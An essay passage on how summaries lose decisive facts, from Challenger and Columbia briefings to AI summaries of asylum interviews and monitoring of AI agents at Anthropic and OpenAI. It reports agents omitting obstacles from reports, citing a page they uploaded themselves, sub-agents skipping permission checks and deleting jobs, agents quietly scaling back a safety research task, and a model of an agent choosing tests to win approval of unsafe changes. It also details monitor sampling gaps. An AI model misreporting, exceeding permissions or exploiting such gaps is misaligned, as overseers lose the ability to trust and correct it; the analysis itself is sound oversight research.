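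At about 11:30, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, phoned Aldrich. The three discussed the ships waiting to recover the boosters and the ice on the launch pad, but Mulloy and Reinartz did not mention the two-and-a-half-hour argument that had just ended. Mulloy later testified that the issue belonged at his own level and had been resolved there.

The objections were omitted from what Aldrich and Moore were told. The managers at Marshall and Thiokol had heard them in full and rejected them, which was disregard rather than omission. Marshall's director, William Lucas, who was outside the launch chain, received a distorted version. He testified that Reinartz told him Thiokol and Marshall had thoroughly discussed a concern about the weather and now agreed it was no problem. Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had first recommended waiting for 53°F, but not that nearly all its engineers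 opposed the launch.

### Why the other routes failed

Senior officials had other ways to learn about the O-ring problem. According to the commission, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters in August 1985 on every earlier case of O-ring erosion. They called the seal critical but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Aldrich testified that these discussions had bypassed his office.

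NASA also tracked open problems in a system whose staff reminded managers to discuss each one at the readiness reviews. Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring entries before anyone had fixed the seals, and the staff marked them as closed by mistake. The launch team had also given its members a direct route by asking them, on the afternoon of 27 January, to call if any problem arose. All these routes depended on people at Thiokol or Marshall reporting the problem, and the managers there considered the risk acceptable.

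The commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the decision makers had known all the facts. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that they would not have launched below 53°F. Such testimony is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few officials would say after seven deaths that they would have launched anyway.

Better evidence comes from the call that night, when George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against its recommendation. An objection from the manufacturer thus carried great weight even with someone who disagreed with it. But by midnight Thiokol officially recommended launching, and a complete report to Aldrich would have had to include that too.

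### The flights without damage

The people on the call had also disagreed about whether cold made the seals worse. The most soot had got past an O-ring on the coldest flight, at 53°F, but some had also done so on a flight at 75°F (24°C). The commission found that the managers had compared only the flights with O-ring damage. The temperatures of those flights were spread between 53°F and 75°F without any clear pattern. The pattern appears only when the flights without damage are there for comparison:

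| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about 1 time in 300. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the commission drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the data.

The managers' comparison used real flights and included every one with damage, but a filter had in effect removed the flights without damage. Anyone who wants to know whether cold raises the rate of damage needs both groups. The records of the 17 flights without damage existed, so someone could have added them that night.

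Roger Boisjoly, one of the two Thiokol engineers who argued hardest against the launch, testified that when he was asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The full comparison would have given him a number, though it's impossible to know whether it would have persuaded the managers.

### A warning that grew weaker

A second warning did reach Aldrich on the morning of the launch, but in a weaker form. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, worried that ice from the launch pad might damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, the head of Rockwell's shuttle division, was in California and told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe.

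Rockwell's objection to the launch weakened from a refusal to a reservation over two steps. Robert Glaysher of Rockwell recalled telling the launch meeting that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered hearing that Rockwell would not give an unqualified approval because the ice posed a small additional risk that nobody could quantify.

This is distortion, although Aldrich was not the only one who failed to hear a refusal. The commission read all the testimony and still found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous. It also concluded that the ice did not cause the accident. A clear refusal might have saved the crew by delaying the launch, but the delay would have had nothing to do with the O-rings.

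### Columbia's damaged wing

On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. During the flight, a team of engineers had assessed the likely damage, and their assessment became shorter each time someone passed it on.

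According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers gave a 40-minute briefing with slides on 24 January to Don McCormack, the manager who coordinated engineering support for the mission. An hour later, McCormack summarised it for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. The official minutes of that meeting did not mention the foam strike.

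The most important fact in the briefing was that Crater, the program the engineers had used to predict the damage, relied on test data from pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated the piece that hit Columbia at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. (Later analysis reduced this to 400 times.) Nobody had shown that Crater's predictions were valid for anything near that size.

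McCormack's summary left out this comparison, which appeared only in the last line of the slide, under the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of data, pointed out that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from a barely detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone on board. He suggested that the title should have been about the models' irrelevance.

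McCormack did pass on some of the doubt. In the transcript in the report by the board (CAIB), he mentions "a lot of uncertainty" about how big the debris was, where it hit and at what angle. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed that it would.

He also correctly reported that the engineers had found no threat to the safety of the flight, but the engineers were wrong. The summary included their conclusion but left out the limits of their method, which a sceptical manager could have used to question it.

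### The photographs nobody took

Ham's team could also have checked the wing's condition by having the US military photograph it in orbit. Engineers and analysts requested such images three times, first on the day after launch. Ham ended the effort on 22 January, two days before McCormack's summary, so the summary's omissions cannot have caused her decision. A fuller summary might at most have led her to reverse it.

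Information about the requests for images was also left out on the way up to Ham. Before ending the effort to get them, she asked several people whether they had a "requirement" for images, but she never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike. She later said she had not known they wanted any. The engineers had sent their request through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command. They then considered adding a slide about the images to the 24 January briefing, but left it out.

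Managers also showed a good deal of disregard for the problem. On the day she stopped the requests, Ham asked colleagues whether foam was too light to endanger the shuttle. One of them replied "NO" and explained how such damage could destroy part of the orbiter during its return. CAIB concluded that management had "displayed no interest in understanding a problem and its implications". A longer summary would have gone to the same managers, so it might not have changed their decision.

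NASA later studied whether it could have saved the crew, at the request of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. It found that by working around the clock, it could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready to launch by 10 February, and that Columbia's crew could have kept their air breathable until 15 February. The board concluded that a rescue would have been "challenging but feasible" if NASA had established before 22 January, the seventh day of the flight, that the damage was potentially catastrophic.

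McCormack gave his summary on the ninth day. By then, part of the five-day margin would have been gone, and NASA would still have had to inspect the wing, so the loss of the earlier requests for images probably mattered more than anything McCormack left out.

### The minister and the uranium deposit

Courts sometimes rule on whether a decision made from an incomplete summary can stand. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), a mining company challenged a decision to grant land in the Alligator Rivers region of northern Australia, where Aboriginal people had made two land claims. A commissioner had recommended the grant in a report that was legally required to comment on the harm the grant might do to others. The report had not made clear that the land included a uranium deposit the company had discovered, and the company later wrote to the government to say so. The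 department's brief to the minister did not mention these letters, and the minister decided in favour of the grant.

All five judges of the High Court of Australia ruled against the minister, though they accepted that ministers work from summaries. The case digest *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* quotes a passage from the judgment stating that nobody can expect a minister to read all the relevant papers, and that relying on a summary of the facts is not unreasonable. If the summary omits something trivial, the decision stands. But if it omits a material fact that the minister must legally consider, the minister has not considered that fact, even if someone else left it out by honest mistake.

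This legal test resembles the idea of a sufficient summary. The law that gives a minister a power also determines, expressly or by implication, what the minister must take into account. A brief can leave out everything else without making the decision invalid.

The minister could have read the letters in the department's own files, but had not, so the decision still did not stand. A company that keeps its agents' logs but decides only from summaries is in a similar position, whatever its legal duties are.

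The omission made the decision invalid because the company's letters could have made a difference. The court did not have to find that the minister would have refused the grant if the brief had been complete, so the ruling does not show that the decision was wrong. The government then considered the matter again, according to a later judgment quoted in vLex's *Peko-Wallsend Ltd v Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and Northern Land Council*.

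### AI summaries of asylum interviews

An official who decides an asylum claim may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more. In 2024, the UK Home Office ran two eight-week pilots of a language model that summarises these transcripts, described in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office does not give separate figures for the two faults, so the share removed for omissions is unknown.

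The officials still had the full transcript, and the summary was not supposed to replace any step of their work. However, it didn't cite the passages it was based on, so officials had to search the transcript to check a statement. Officials with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. They may have saved some of that time by finding their way around a case more quickly, and some by reading less of it.

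Only 26 officials answered the survey after the first pilot. Of these, 77% felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave them the right amount of information. About six people (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

Reviewers then checked the quality of a sample of decisions. About the same proportion passed whether or not the officials had used the tool, and none of the reasons given for failed decisions involved the tool. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if officials worked from those too. At the pilot's rate, 10,000 interviews would produce about 900 such summaries.

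In interviews, officials also said the summaries had not influenced their decisions. They could judge this well for statements they had read and checked, but less well for facts the summaries had left out.

The evaluation identifies no claim whose outcome changed because of a summary. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, argues that omissions may affect case outcomes in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable. It also raises the question of how the errors were distributed by nationality and language. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledges that the pilot was too small to test every group.

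The tool could also lead to disputes like the one over the uranium deposit. A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law service, stresses that the Home Office's tools write new text for the official instead of indexing the original material. According to the opinion, applicants might be able to challenge decisions on the basis of its findings. The Australian ruling does not bind British courts, but an applicant could make a similar argument if a summary had left out a material part of the interview.

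The opinion describes the tools as in use, but the Home Office had not put the summary tool into regular operation when it gave the written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. In March, a minister still referred only to pilots (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

### Comparing two groups of readers

Inquiries have to estimate what better-informed officials would have done, while an experiment can compare people who read the source with people who read only the summary. In the UC San Diego experiment with product reviews, people who read AI summaries said they would buy the product more often than people who read the original reviews, by 32 percentage points. If the two groups and their products were otherwise alike, the summaries changed at least 32 of every 100 choices. The true number could be higher, because some summaries may have discouraged people from buying a product they would have chosen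 after reading the original review, which would partly offset the increase.

This is stronger evidence of an effect on decisions than any official's testimony, but it does not isolate the effect of omission. A summariser can turn a mixed review into a positive one by leaving out criticism, rewording it, or both. The participants also only said what they would buy, without spending any money.

Testing the effect of omission alone would require two versions of the same summary that differ in a single fact. Chen did this with an AI agent's rules. A fair test of people's decisions would also have to let them open the source, as the asylum officials could.

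### How such cases come to light

We know about these omissions because someone had a reason to go back to the source. The shuttle commissions could question witnesses and collect internal documents after public disasters. Peko-Wallsend had written the missing letters, so it knew what the minister should have received, and it could afford to sue. An asylum applicant who never sees the summary is much less likely to discover what it left out.

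Senior managers approved Challenger's launch without hearing about O-ring damage, and they had done the same at least once before. A shuttle returned from a flight in the autumn of 1985 with damaged O-rings, and the commission found that nobody mentioned this at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. The O-rings were damaged on that flight too, but it landed safely. If Challenger had also landed safely, probably no public report would have recorded either omission.

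Many omissions are never discovered, so the known cases understate how often summaries leave out important facts. They also exaggerate how often such omissions cause harm, because most of the known cases ended badly.

Hindsight also makes the right summary look easier to write than it was. By 2003, the shuttle programme had more than 5,000 critical items and some 3,200 waivers, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Someone preparing a short briefing before a flight has to choose which of them to mention without knowing, as investigators do after an accident, which ones matter.

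The example of the 10,000 agent sessions shows why it matters how a case was found. Suppose the company opens the log of a session with an unremarkable summary only when a customer complains, and 3 of the 30 customers with an unmentioned deletion do so. The company knows of three omissions but can't tell whether there are others. If it had instead opened 1,000 of these logs at random, it would also have found about three on average. Three in a random sample would suggest that there are about 30 in all. The Home Office's 9% doesn't depend on complaints either, because the specialists checked every summary in the pilot.

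## What does this mean for people who oversee AI through summaries?

The Home Office's specialists could check every summary because their pilot was small. A company whose AI agents run millions of sessions has to choose which records people will open, and it usually bases that choice on a summary, a score or another model's verdict.

### Anthropic's monitor for computer use

Sumers and colleagues describe how Anthropic's system for monitoring computer use condensed activity twice, first into a summary of each interaction and then into a report that usually covered one user. The interaction summary had to include what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language. The report had to break the user's activity down by type and analyse possible harms.

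The prompt also defined the levels of harm used to rate each report, with examples. The model had instructions to flag plainly harmful activity even if none of the examples covered it, and it did flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not among the examples. A conventional classifier learns to recognise a fixed set of harms and can easily miss such activity.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared the interaction summaries with the originals. For each summary, they answered "yes", "mostly", "partially" or "no" to whether it was accurate and whether it was complete. They rated 96% as at least mostly accurate and 98% as at least mostly complete. The summariser was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much weaker than current models.

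### What a completeness score of 98% leaves open

If 98% of 10,000 summaries are complete enough, the other 200 lack something important. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 sessions contain a detail that should decide the case. If omissions are equally likely in every session, about 2 of those details will be missing from the summaries. But the completeness rate would still be 98% if the 200 incomplete summaries left out all 100 details, or none of them.

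More generally, if a share m of the summaries is incomplete and a share p of the sessions contains a decisive detail, the summaries are guaranteed to keep at least 1 − m/p of the decisive details. If m is as large as p, the summaries could omit all of them. To guarantee keeping 90 of the 100 details, the summariser would need a completeness score of 99.9%.

The summariser in the running example leaves out 30 of the 100 unauthorised deletions but nothing else that matters. Its completeness score would still be 99.7%, higher than Anthropic's.

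Anthropic's summariser was probably far from the worst case. The safeguards team's sample included red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to misuse the model, so harmful sessions were probably more common in it than in ordinary use. The summariser also had a description of the harms to look for. However, Sumers and colleagues give one completeness figure for the whole sample, and measuring how many harmful details survived would require a separate figure for the harmful sessions.

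The team also compared the harm levels with human reviewers' verdicts. It measured precision, the share of flagged users who had broken the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breakers whom the system had flagged. But reviewers opened the original interactions only when they agreed that a report pointed to a likely violation. If a report left out the harm, the reviewer would normally have judged that user harmless too, so the omission would not have lowered the measured recall.

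In the example, a reviewer who opens only the logs of the 70 sessions whose summaries mention a deletion will find 70 deletions and no false alarms. In those logs alone, precision and recall are both 100%, but the true recall is 70%. The random interactions that Anthropic's reviewers read do not solve this problem, because they came from users already under suspicion. By reading them, reviewers could clear an innocent user but would still miss a guilty one whose report looked clean.

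### Patterns across many records

Some harms are visible only across many records, and a reviewer can learn more about them from a summary than from any single original. Suppose one user in 1,000 runs a click farm, and click farms are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that the user runs a click farm from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is too low to justify an investigation. Twenty such requests, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, and raise the chance to 99.9%.

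This kind of evidence also remains useful when some summaries omit it. If 5 of the 20 summaries leave out the request, the other 15 still raise the chance to 97%. But an unauthorised deletion may happen only once, and if that session's summary leaves it out, no other summary makes up for the loss. Hierarchical summarisation is therefore much better suited to detecting repeated misuse than to detecting a single serious act.

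Carefully reading everything was not a realistic alternative to summaries in 2025. A model could review only one long interaction at a time, and Sumers and colleagues considered it impractical, and possibly a breach of privacy, for people to read unflagged traffic. The worst behaviour the system found among ordinary users was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic has since made a similar case for keeping customers' data longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, describes a move towards keeping data from the most capable models for 30 days. One reason is attacks in which someone uses a stolen account or key against the customer who owns it. Anthropic caught several of these only by looking across many requests over time. Customers whose agreements say Anthropic keeps none of their data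 would have to give up that protection.

The 30 days also limit how long anyone can go back to the originals. An investigator who thinks of a new question in the second month would have only the flags and summaries the company had kept.

### How companies monitor agents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now have models read agents' transcripts directly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes how the company monitors complete transcripts of internal use, including the model's written reasoning. It also monitors all use by outside customers in which the model calls tools. By November, OpenAI monitored its frontier models in most settings, including every internal setting where they had tools, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

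In its first five months, OpenAI's earlier monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of transcripts, and about a thousand conversations went to people, as Entre Líneas reports in *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI*. That is fewer than 1 in 10,000. The monitor may have read each transcript in full, but for nearly every session, the human reviewers knew only that there had been no alert.

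Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic was less complete this summer. The table is based on the account by ai.rud.is. A completion is what the model writes in one call, and the prompt is everything it receives, including the user's messages.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models in common agent programs | Completion | All |
| Reasoning models, with signs of tool use | Completion | 5% |
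| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, with gaps |

The only monitor that covers all of its traffic does not receive the prompt. It could see that an agent had deleted a folder, but not the user's request to leave the folder alone, unless the agent repeated that request in its own text. Its full coverage may therefore be less useful than it sounds for questions such as whether a deletion was authorised.

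With a sampling rate of 0.2%, any particular call has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. A deletion is more likely to reach it, because an agent resends its earlier conversation with every call. If 99 more calls follow the deletion and the software never compacts the context, 100 calls contain the deletion, and the monitor has an 18% chance of receiving at least one of them. After a compaction, later calls contain only a summary of the earlier conversation, which may leave out the deletion.

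A further automated step removes false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read. Incidents in cybersecurity tests led Anthropic to raise its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, all of those incidents happened in the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%.

The same account includes a real case similar to the running example. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start several sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No one was monitoring the employee's use of AI or the sub-agents' work, so the company found out from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but without a record it cannot confirm this,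 and neither could a better monitor or a more careful investigator now.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending this monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

### When nobody finds anything

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its agents sabotaged a project last month. The monitoring for that month produced no alerts. How far this should reassure the company depends on how likely the monitoring was to catch the sabotage if it happened:

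| Chance of catching the sabotage | Chance that it happened, given no alerts |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9.98% |
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 70% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The top row could describe a monitor that recognises every act of sabotage it sees but receives only one record in 500. If that monitor finds no sabotage, this is almost no evidence that none occurred. A company could honestly report "We found no sabotage" in all four cases, so anyone who reads that report also needs to know what the company looked at and how often its methods catch a known case.

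A monitor can also produce no alerts because it isn't running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports about 133 million exchanges by 50,000 people on these platforms during that period. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so there were no alerts from these platforms, whatever the contractors typed.

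Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 searched them, and people then read the 62 flagged conversations that were not deliberate tests and found no worrying misuse. This result also depends on what Sonnet 5 flagged, since nobody read the rest. But Anthropic argues that real help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. If so, Sonnet 5 would have had many chances to flag anyone getting that help, so finding nothing is better evidence here than it would be in a search for a single deletion.

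Asking more people to review the same summaries adds little. Suppose each reviewer overlooks a random 10% of the 70 deletions that the summaries mention. One reviewer finds 63 on average, two together find about 69, and three find nearly all 70. The extra reviewers catch deletions that the first one missed, but nobody can find the 30 that the summaries omit by reading only the summaries. If a manager, a safety team and a board all approve a system on the basis of one briefing, all three can check its reasoning, but none can check what its writer left out. The company would gain an independent check if one of the three worked from the logs instead.

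### When the agent writes the report

The summariser is often the system under review. For example, a coding agent writes a few sentences about its work when it finishes, and many users read nothing else.

When an agent reports on its own work, the same misunderstanding can cause both a mistake and its omission from the report. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's backups because it takes them for temporary files. It will probably write "removed temporary files" in its report. A separate summariser working from the log might at least give the folder's name. So even an honest agent may leave out its worst mistakes more often than its other actions.

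The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes OpenAI's two newest models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On most other alignment tests, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

A report can mislead its reader by leaving out an obstacle the agent met. For example, an agent might be told to check a calculation against last year's accounts but be unable to find them. If it reports only that "the figures are consistent", that may be true of the figures it had, but the user will still think someone has compared them with the accounts.

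According to OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, in Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because of how the model described its work to users. The other reason was that the model did not stay within its authorisation reliably enough. The two faults are worse together, because a user who relies on the model's report may not learn that it exceeded its permissions. OpenAI's system card also lists misleading accounts of experiments as one way a model could corrupt the research that later safety decisions depend on.

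Citations help only if they lead to something the agent did not write. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a task in which an unreleased OpenAI agent had to name lakes above a certain size and cite a web page. The agent found the right lakes but could not provide the citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. Anyone who followed the link would have found that the source fully agreed with the answer. The page looked like side information, in the sense used earlier, but contained only the agent's own report.

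Agents sometimes record a problem openly, but no human reads the record. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, describes a safety research experiment in which several Claude agents searched for training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave. One agent had misgivings, decided to polish known methods instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this down in a notebook all the agents shared. Other agents read the note and did the same.

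The researchers were following the automatic scores, the data the agents produced and summaries of the work, all of which looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slow and opened the notebook. The full explanation was there in plain language, and the researchers could have found it on the first day. Finding it would have been much harder if the agents had kept their reasons out of the notebook.

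### How true reports can win approval for unsafe changes

A report writer can mislead a careful reader without saying anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor cannot lie about what an investigation finds, but can choose what kind of investigation to carry out.

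The same numbers apply to an AI agent that proposes changes to a company's software. Suppose 30 of every 100 changes are safe. The agent gains from every approval, and the reviewer approves a change if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no report, each change is 30% likely to be safe, so the reviewer rejects all 100. With a full report on each change, the reviewer approves only the 30 safe ones.

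The agent can do better by choosing which test to run. Suppose it finds a test that all 30 safe changes and 30 of the 70 unsafe changes pass. It runs this test on every change and reports the results truthfully. Half of the 60 changes that pass are safe, so the reviewer approves all 60. The other 40 are certainly unsafe, so the reviewer rejects them.

No reporting rule could get this reviewer to approve more changes. The reviewer approves a change only if at least half of the changes with the same report are safe, so with 30 safe changes, at most 60 can be approved. In general, the highest possible share of approvals is the share of safe changes divided by the probability of safety that the reviewer requires, here 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

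These reports do not help the reviewer make more correct decisions. Without them, the reviewer can reject everything and be right on 70 of 100 changes. With them, the reviewer correctly approves 30 and correctly rejects 40, which also makes 70. The reports remove about 0.28 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each change, but the agent has chosen the test so that this information does not raise the reviewer's score. This is another reason not to judge a summary by how many bits it retains.

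A stricter reviewer is harder to exploit. If the reviewer approves only changes that are at least 90% likely to be safe, the agent can get at most 33 of 100 changes approved on average, about 3 of them unsafe. That standard makes sense if approving an unsafe change is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one. For software that many people depend on, the ratio may be higher.

In the model, the agent settles on a rule in advance, and the reviewer knows the rule and reasons correctly from it. Real reviewers usually know neither the rule nor the share of changes that are safe. A reviewer who believed that passing the test proved a change safe would be easier to mislead, and an agent could get all 100 changes approved by picking an easier test. A real agent may not be trying to win approval, but the problem can arise without any planning, because training that rewarded approvals would tend to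 reinforce whatever reporting habits produced them.

*Bayesian persuasion*, an online forum post in which an economist connects the model to persuasive AI, also raises the objection that in most cases nobody could list all the possible states of the world. The exact figure of 60% depends on such a list. A reviewer can use the best defence without one, by choosing the tests instead of leaving that choice to the agent, or by opening some of the changes without relying on the report.

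### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Some users supervise an agent by following its reasoning, the text a model writes for itself as it works. Anthropic has shown users a summary of this reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4, according to ai.rud.is. For Claude Fable 5, it also began shortening the text the model writes between tool calls. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces each such passage of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase.

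Anthropic uses summaries to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. When Anthropic tested its defences by training models on real transcripts, the defences clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. The summaries protect Anthropic because they remove information that a reader could have used, and no competitor can restore it by processing the summaries further.

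Users who supervise agents receive the same summaries. Anthropic's tests measured how much a model can learn from them, not whether a user can still find, for example, the sentence in which an agent doubted that it was allowed to delete a folder. A summariser that kept every such doubt and removed only the technical steps would both limit distillation and support oversight, but the distillation tests cannot show whether Anthropic's summariser does this.

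The full reasoning is also incomplete, because a model can leave information out of it. According to OpenAI's safety overview, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. At Anthropic, the programs that grade models during training repeatedly received the models' reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. In the affected training runs, the graders received the reasoning in up to 5.1% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview and in 0.2% to 2.7% for other models, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*.

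A user who reads only a summary of a model's reasoning may not learn why the model deleted a folder, either because the model never wrote the reason down or because the summariser left it out. A company's own monitors can avoid the summariser's omissions by reading the original text, but they also can't see reasons the model never wrote down.

### What California receives

In some of these pipelines, the last reader is a government office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Among other things, the law requires large developers of the most advanced models to assess whether their internal use of those models could cause a catastrophe and to tell the state about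 the results.

According to the official digest of California's *SB 53*, developers must send the Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. A legislative analysis gives the schedule as every three months, though an alternative arrangement is possible. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so journalists and researchers cannot compare them with what they know from other sources.

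Even lawyers' descriptions of this duty can leave out the important word, "summary". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a duty to disclose "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use to a state agency. The quotation is accurate but starts after the words "a summary of", so a reader who had only that sentence would think the agency receives the assessments themselves.

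An agent deleted some jobs on Anthropic's cluster. The company believes this was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. If someone shortened this to "an agent deleted some jobs by mistake", an official who read only that summary could not tell that the explanation was a guess. The summary would be much more reassuring than the evidence, though its writer might only have wanted to save space.

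An assessment can also leave out a whole system. When Anthropic published its previous risk report in February, its biological classifiers had been off on the contractors' platforms for about nine months. The report did not cover those platforms, so a regulator could have read a complete summary of it without learning about the gap.

The developer writes the summary about its own models and may gain from a favourable impression, like the agent in the persuasion example. It also chooses many of the tests behind the assessment. To counter this, a regulator could ask which systems the assessment covered, which tests the developer ran and what share of the traffic its monitors received. The answers would show how much weight to give a sentence such as "we found no evidence of sabotage".

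The public instead receives a transparency report, which a developer must publish before deploying a new frontier model. Large developers must include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Outside evaluators sometimes get closer to the evidence than the public or the state. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February report, the nonprofit evaluator METR had an internal review of the report, some internal monitoring results, and details of a staff survey. It also had, from an earlier review, five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report.

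SB 53 also provides two ways for information to bypass the developers' summaries. The public, as well as developers, can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law extends whistleblower protections. An engineer who has read the logs can use these routes to report a danger that the quarterly summary left out. They are less useful for a danger like the one in the contractors' conversations, which nobody at the company knew about while the classifiers were off.

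## How can the loss be measured and limited?

Developers can test a summariser by planting a known problem in its input and checking whether the summary reports it. Anthropic could have discovered much sooner that its classifiers were off on the contractors' platforms if someone had run a similar test by sending a known violation through and waiting for an alert.

### Planting known details

A company can take the log of a clean session, insert an unauthorised deletion and check whether the summary mentions it. Nobody has to read the log, because the company knows what it added. Ten such logs would probably be enough to reveal the problem in the running example, where the summariser leaves out 30% of the deletions. The chance that all ten summaries mention the deletion is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

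Wang and colleagues used this method in their study of context compaction, combining 15 rules with 50 histories of each type to get 750 tests. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the rule, and the researchers compared its judgments with those of another model and a person.

Planted details can behave differently from real ones. In these tests, a simple method that kept only the five most recent turns of the conversation preserved at most 0.4% of the planted rules, but 17.5% of the rules from real software projects. In some of the real sessions, the agent had repeated the rule while it worked, so a later turn still contained it. A planted deletion likewise leaves no trace elsewhere in the log unless the tester also adds the error messages and repairs that would have followed. Without them, the summariser may look worse than it is. A clumsily inserted detail can make the summariser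 look better than it is, because the detail stands out.

Planting also covers only the problems the tester thought of. A summariser that passes the test for deletions may still fail to mention copied customer data.

### Asking questions that the record can answer

A tester can also write questions from the source record and give them to a reader who has only the summary. *QFS-Composer* (2026) describes how an existing measure, QuestEval, automates this. One model writes questions about the source, and another tries to answer them from the source and from the summary. The summary's score drops for each important question that the second model can answer only from the source.

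*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* tested each of the 323 hidden facts with a multiple-choice question that always included the option "the note does not say". This option separates omissions from errors and lets the reader avoid guessing. In the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol lost the most, its ordinary notes contained 24% of the facts, while notes written with the full record in view contained 47%.

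The score depends on what counts as an answer. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) counts a question as answered if a reader can work out the answer from the summary, so its question scores tend to be higher than its scores for finding the facts themselves.

The result of a question-based test also depends on who chooses the questions. According to *LongSumEval* (2026), most of these tests focus on named people, places and things, and neglect questions about why and how. For an agent's log, the questions might cover which folder the agent opened but not whether the user had agreed to a deletion. If the same model writes both the summary and the questions, it may leave the same facts out of both.

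### Giving one reviewer the record and the summary

The most direct test of a summary's effect is to have the same reviewer decide each case twice, once from the record and once from the summary, and count the changed verdicts. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) did this with companies' financial disclosures. Even with one of the better methods of summarising earnings calls, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed in 20.5% of cases. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) uses the same design to test how models judge a document's relevance to a search.

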